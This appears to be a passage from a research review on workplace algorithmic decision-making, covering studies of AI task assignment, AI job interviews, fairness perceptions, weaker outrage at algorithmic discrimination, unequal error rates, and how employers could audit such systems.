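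Bai and colleagues changed only who seemed to assign the work, but when an employer actually hands assignment over to software, the assignments change too. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where 95 analysts handled 1,405 cases against companies. Managers assigned cases to 39 of the analysts, and an algorithm assigned cases to the other 56. The managers' group finished 40% of its cases on time, and the algorithm's group finished about 5 percentage points fewer. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, using knowledge that the algorithm lacked.

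The 5-point drop is only borderline significant (p = .07), and it shrinks to 4.3 points, with a much larger standard error, without controls for case and analyst characteristics. The data came from the agency's records, which do not include fairness ratings. The algorithm divided the work more evenly, and the analysts may well have thought it fairer while getting less done. Adding suggested completion dates to a case raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mostly where managers had assigned the cases. This suggests software can help without taking over the decision.

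People may react differently to performance feedback than to task assignment. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment in which AI raised employees' productivity by giving them better feedback, but telling them that the feedback came from an AI lowered their productivity. Lee found a similar difference in fairness ratings between assigning and evaluating work. However, the Mechanical Turk field experiment on AI management found that telling people an AI is involved does not always matter.

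### What job applicants do

Job applicants can easily show what they think of AI by withdrawing. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision.

Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes results showing that applicants in the AI interview group were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days than those in the human interview group. These figures are for all applicants, so most of the gain in retention comes from the extra offers. Among people who started the job, those interviewed by AI were about as likely to stay a month as those interviewed by a human (1.17 / 1.18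 ≈ 0.99). Applicants in both groups accepted offers at similar rates and gave the interviews similar ratings.

Nearly four in five of Jabarian and Henkel's applicants chose the AI interviewer when they had the choice, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, even though applicants rated the AI as less natural and about 7% of its interviews had technical problems. Most of Claudy's participants preferred the human, but they were choosing who would decide about them. Jabarian and Henkel's applicants knew only that an AI would ask the questions, and they may have chosen it because it was available sooner.

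Other applicants drop out when asked to do an AI interview. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, added a 30 to 40-minute AI interview to the application for a junior programming job, and about 75% of those invited did not complete it. The comparison group had no interview at that stage, so the dropouts may have objected to the AI or to the extra half hour. Education, experience, gender and CV quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of the dropouts reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed the interview but failed, so dropping out may partly reflect a less serious job search.

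Aka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Avery and colleagues (2026) with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate cut the share who continued by about 53%. The drop was largest among women and the best-qualified applicants. But in an earlier experiment by Avery's team, which Strobel summarises, telling job seekers that an AI would evaluate their applications attracted more highly qualified women. The results may differ because applicants like the idea of an impartial evaluator but dislike talking to a camera.

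None of this shows how applicants react when an AI accepts or rejects them, because recruiters made the decisions in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment. The closest evidence covers only rejection. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which having a human manager review an AI's rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. These reactions did not include decisions to reapply or complain.

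### Which findings carry over

The table lists comparisons between a human and an AI or automated process, from imagined decisions to real work.

| Study | Setting | Fairness ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* | Imagined application | Human much fairer | No difference in intention to apply |
| *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders* | Imagined job | AI fairer | More willing to speak up to AI |
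| Strobel | Game with money | No clear difference | Less effort under automated process |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Real applications | Interview ratings similar (not fairness) | Offers accepted at similar rates |
| Bai and colleagues | Real warehouse work | AI much fairer | Faster work under AI |
| Ferreira and Cermeño León | Real office work | Not measured | Fewer cases finished on time under algorithm |

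Fairness ratings and behaviour changed together when people imagined speaking up and when they picked goods in a warehouse. In the bonus game, effort fell but fairness ratings did not clearly change. In the loan game, fairness ratings fell but people stayed at the same rate. A fairness survey is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what employees do.

People in real workplaces still believe that software is more impartial than a manager, at least when the decision is who gets which task. Self-interest continues to influence people's fairness judgments over repeated decisions. In the loan game, people favoured by the biased model rated it no less fair than people judged by the fair model rated theirs, even though they could see in every round that the other group was doing worse.

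People rate AI decision-makers more favourably than humans after bad news and less favourably after good news, but whether their behaviour follows the same pattern has hardly been tested. Only Corgnet's laboratory work on dismissals suggests that it does. The experiments on competence information, faces, explanations and appeals in AI decisions measured answers to questions, not effort, complaints or resignations.

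A large employer could fill part of this gap by having a recruiter and an AI system independently assess every applicant. When they agree, the letter can truthfully name either one as having reached the decision, so the employer can choose at random which to name. It could then compare how many people in each group accept their offers, ask for a review or apply again. With 10,000 rejected applicants, of whom 10% would normally reapply, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.7 percentage points in that rate.

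## When a decision seems fair but is not

Fairness ratings don't reliably predict what people do after a decision. They also don't reliably show whether the decision was fair, because most people who give them know little beyond their own result. An employee turned down by software can't tell from her letter whether it turns down people like her more often than others, and an employee it promoted has little reason to ask.

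### A biased system with a good average rating

Suppose software decides which of a company's 1,000 employees move up a pay grade. Group A has 800 members and group B has 200, and 90% of each group meet the criteria. The software never promotes anyone who falls short, but it wrongly refuses 5% of the qualified people in group A and 25% of those in group B. Employees judge it only by their own result, rating it 6 out of 7 on average after a promotion and 5 after a refusal. That one-point gap is about as large as the difference that passing or failing made among the Mechanical Turk workers.

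| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 200 |
| Meet the criteria | 720 | 180 |
| Promotions | 684 | 135 |
| Wrongful refusals | 36 | 45 |
| Correct refusals | 80 | 20 |
| Average fairness rating | 5.86 | 5.68 |

The average rating for the whole company is 5.82, and it would have been 5.86 if the software had treated group B as well as group A. Comparing the two groups helps only a little, because if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a survey that every employee answered would detect the 0.18-point gap between the groups about one time in three. Software that made no mistakes would average only 5.5 if half the staff met the criteria. The problem is worse in hiring, because employers mostly survey the people they hired.

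People rate a system lower when they know it is biased. The Mechanical Turk workers did so after seeing a table of unequal error rates, though their own result affected their ratings more. But people can only see such a table if someone compiles it. In the hiring experiment in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants who noticed that the algorithm was biased rated it as less fair, but not everyone noticed. Those who did were also more negative about algorithms in general, so they may have been looking for faults.

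### Weaker outrage when an algorithm discriminates

Even people who know that a system discriminates may mind less than if a manager had done the same. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of this. In the second, 770 Americans read that auditors had found why a technology company hired almost no women. Depending on the version, an HR specialist or a self-learning algorithm had systematically given women lower ratings when screening applications. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73.4 when the specialist was responsible and 61.1 when the algorithm was.

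Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap to motive, because participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced (59.4) than the specialist (74.7). They tested this in another study by changing what participants read about the algorithm's programmers, while the female applicants lost the same jobs in both versions. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 when the programmers worked for a firm known to be hostile to women, and 4.96 when their firm was known for treating women well.

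The first 240 participants in the second study did not show a significant difference (p = .098), so the researchers recruited more, which raised the risk of a false positive. But the final difference was large enough to remain credible despite that risk, and the gaps in five replications ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations.

Weaker outrage could make it harder for victims to get redress. In the last study, 225 men judged a lawsuit by the rejected women. Their support for holding the company liable averaged 66.6 out of 100 when a specialist had discriminated and 49.1 when an algorithm had. However, the lawsuit alleged intentional discrimination, and participants may have been right to think that the software had no intent. Bigman and colleagues do not call the weaker outrage irrational, but they worry that discrimination by an algorithm may more easily "go unnoticed and unopposed".

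An employer could not rely on software to protect its reputation, though. In the third study, before participants learned of the discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that did not (23.6 against 11.4). Afterwards, their outrage at the two companies did not differ significantly (64.5 and 60.2). They rated both hiring processes as very unfair, at about 18 and 20 out of 100.

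Other researchers have found that people judge algorithms more harshly. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked Americans about identical employment and unemployment decisions made by humans and algorithms. Respondents thought the algorithms were less fair and more prone to error, but not consistently more biased. They were also slightly more willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decision.

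Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people ten predictions about whether loan applicants would repay. Four of the predictions were wrong, all about applicants who had repaid. In one version these applicants were two men and two women, and in the other they were four women. Participants rated the predictions about a third of a standard deviation less fair when told that a statistical model, rather than a human analyst, had made them. Mok and colleagues also conclude that people judge a model more harshly than a human for biased errors. But they compared the model with the human separately for biased and unbiased errors, which does not show that the gap in ratings was larger when the errors were biased.

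People may be reluctant to attribute malice to an algorithm but still willing to judge it incompetent. Bigman's participants read that a person or an algorithm had treated women worse, which raises the question of motive, whereas Mok's watched a predictor make repeated mistakes. This account is also consistent with Treyger's respondents, who found algorithms more error-prone but no more biased. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports a conflicting result. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing.

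### Unequal results that look legitimate

People must recognise discrimination before they can be outraged by it. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people are less likely to see a gender or racial disparity as biased if an algorithm produced it. They argue that people believe an algorithm applies its rules regardless of whom it is judging. Someone who believes this and sees an algorithm promote few women may naturally conclude that few women deserved promotion. Bonezzi and Ostinelli also found that people were more likely to endorse such stereotypes, and less willing to act against the disparity, when an algorithm had produced it. These stereotypes also harm members of the group whom the software never assessed.

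Bigman and colleagues looked for a similar effect and did not find it. Their participants' agreement that men are better at mathematics was equally low whether an algorithm or a specialist had discriminated (19.8 and 19.7 out of 100). But these participants already knew that discrimination had caused the women's ratings, so they did not need to explain the disparity by ability. Stereotypes may grow more easily when nobody has investigated, as in most companies.

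In seven studies, Jago and Laurin (2022, *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*) found that people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans because algorithms seem more accurate and less emotional. People who expected discrimination were therefore more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them, until they learned how algorithms are trained.

Later evidence only weakly supports the simple remedy this suggests, which is to tell people that algorithms can copy human bias. Choi and Chao's reminder had an uncertain effect. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, told some of their 716 participants that algorithms learn from human decisions and repeat their biases. This made little or no difference to how people judged a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants.

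Information about past injustice in hiring made white participants think worse of the algorithm, but it made participants from racial minorities trust the algorithm more and find it fairer. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice makes algorithms look objective by comparison. The information reassured the people with the most to lose from the algorithm, although participants in every group still thought the algorithm largely unfair.

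Most of these studies asked onlookers. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that members of stigmatised groups were also slower to see bias in an algorithm's decisions. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) found that when an algorithm discriminated against women, older adults or racial minorities, they responded more negatively to the company if the cause was unrepresentative training data or a stand-in for group membership, such as a postcode. In practice, rejected people seldom learn the cause.

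### When people accept unequal error rates

Unequal error rates do not always mean that a system treats a group unfairly. Groups can have different error rates because their underlying distributions differ, even when the software applies the same rule to everyone. This is called the problem of infra-marginality because an error rate averages over everyone on one side of a cut-off, not just those at the margin.

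Suppose software correctly estimates each applicant's chance of doing a job well and accepts everyone above 50%.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 with a 90% chance, 50 with a 10% chance | 50 with a 60% chance, 50 with a 40% chance |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Good applicants refused | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) |

The groups are equally able and the cut-off is the same, but the software rejects four times as many good applicants from group D because it is worse at telling good applicants from weak ones in that group. That may be because performance in their kind of work is less predictable, or because the company has collected poorer data about them. The company could fix the second problem, but it can't tell from the error rates alone which problem it has.

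Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people what they considered fair in such a situation. The scenario was an AI system that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants learned how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone, for example 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. In some questions they also learned how much training data there was for each race. They then rated the fairness of three versions of a joint system:

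- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. It scored significantly above the 83% compromise but less clearly above the version with 88% for both. The second result is surprising because the 88% version would give Race B better diagnoses without making Race A's worse. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that anyone could build the better system.

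Participants took the cause of the accuracy gap between races into account. They did not rate any version significantly fairer than the others when the race with the more accurate model also had 3 or 20 times as much data. When that race had less data, a shortage of data could not explain the gap, and participants mostly preferred to keep the gap.

Of the 380 people who started the survey, 295 dropped out or failed the researchers' quality checks. Most of the remaining 85 had some technical training, and all were judging on behalf of imaginary patients. A real patient of Race B might be less willing than they were to accept a 78% system just because the gap had a legitimate cause. An employer could also exploit people's willingness to accept such explanations by describing a gap caused by its own poor records as a natural difference between groups.

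### The same reassurance for good and bad decisions

Suppose an employer adds a line to its refusal letters saying that its AI assesses performance very accurately. The line may help an employee accept a sound decision, but it may also stop her from objecting to a wrong one, and she can't tell which she has received. In the robber game, losers gave higher ratings to the manager described as more competent, although the software had drawn the winner at random.

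An accuracy figure can be true and still mislead the people with the best grounds for complaint. The software in the pay-grade example decides correctly in 919 of 1,000 cases, so the company could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy. For group B, though, the software is about 78% accurate, and 45 of the 65 refusals it gives that group are mistakes.

There is still a good case for reassurance, because it can help people accept correct decisions. An employee who wrongly believes that software has cheated her may spend months on a hopeless complaint or leave a job she likes. If protests force an employer to go back to a manager who makes more mistakes, more people will be wrongly refused.

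Some fair procedures also look unfair. The University of Amsterdam's *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes three experiments with 3,621 participants, who often avoided learning job candidates' gender or race even though they knew that ignoring it would make hiring more biased and less accurate. If interviewers systematically score men too high, an employer can correct the scores only by taking gender into account. Applicants might well object, and the employer would be right to try to persuade them that the correction is fair.

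Whether reassurance does more good than harm depends on how often the system is wrong. If the reassurance persuaded one in ten refused employees in the pay-grade example not to appeal, it would prevent about ten hopeless appeals and eight justified ones. If the software made no mistakes, it would prevent only hopeless ones. An employer that has not checked its refusals doesn't know how many justified appeals the reassurance would prevent, so it should not offer it. An employer that has checked can give employees more useful information than praise for the software, such as how many refusals reviewers overturned in their own department and how to appeal.

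### Surveys and audits

Fairness surveys can show whether people understood the reasons they received, felt respected and knew they could appeal. A sudden fall in ratings after a software update is worth investigating. Employees' comments can also reveal errors that nobody else would notice, such as a missing sales account.

An employer has to examine the decisions themselves to learn whether they are fair. In the pay-grade example, if reviewers rechecked 30 refusals from each group without knowing the software's reasons, they would find about 21 mistakes in group B and 9 in group A. This is much stronger evidence than 1,000 questionnaires would give. Reviewers who checked only the promotions would find no mistakes.

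Outcomes are harder to audit than paperwork because an employer rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Courts have the same difficulty with defendants they jail before trial. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* addressed this problem in New York City by using the near-random assignment of cases to different decision-makers. It estimated that an algorithm would recommend releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct before trial, even though the algorithm's training data did not include race. Defendants could not have discovered this disparity from their own cases, so a survey of them would not have revealed it.

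An employer could get similar evidence by hiring a small random sample of the applicants its software rejects and seeing how they perform. If the software rejects more good applicants from one group, infra-marginality is a possible explanation, and the next step is to check whether the employer has less or worse information about that group. An employer that deletes gender and race from all its records to appear impartial can't make these comparisons.
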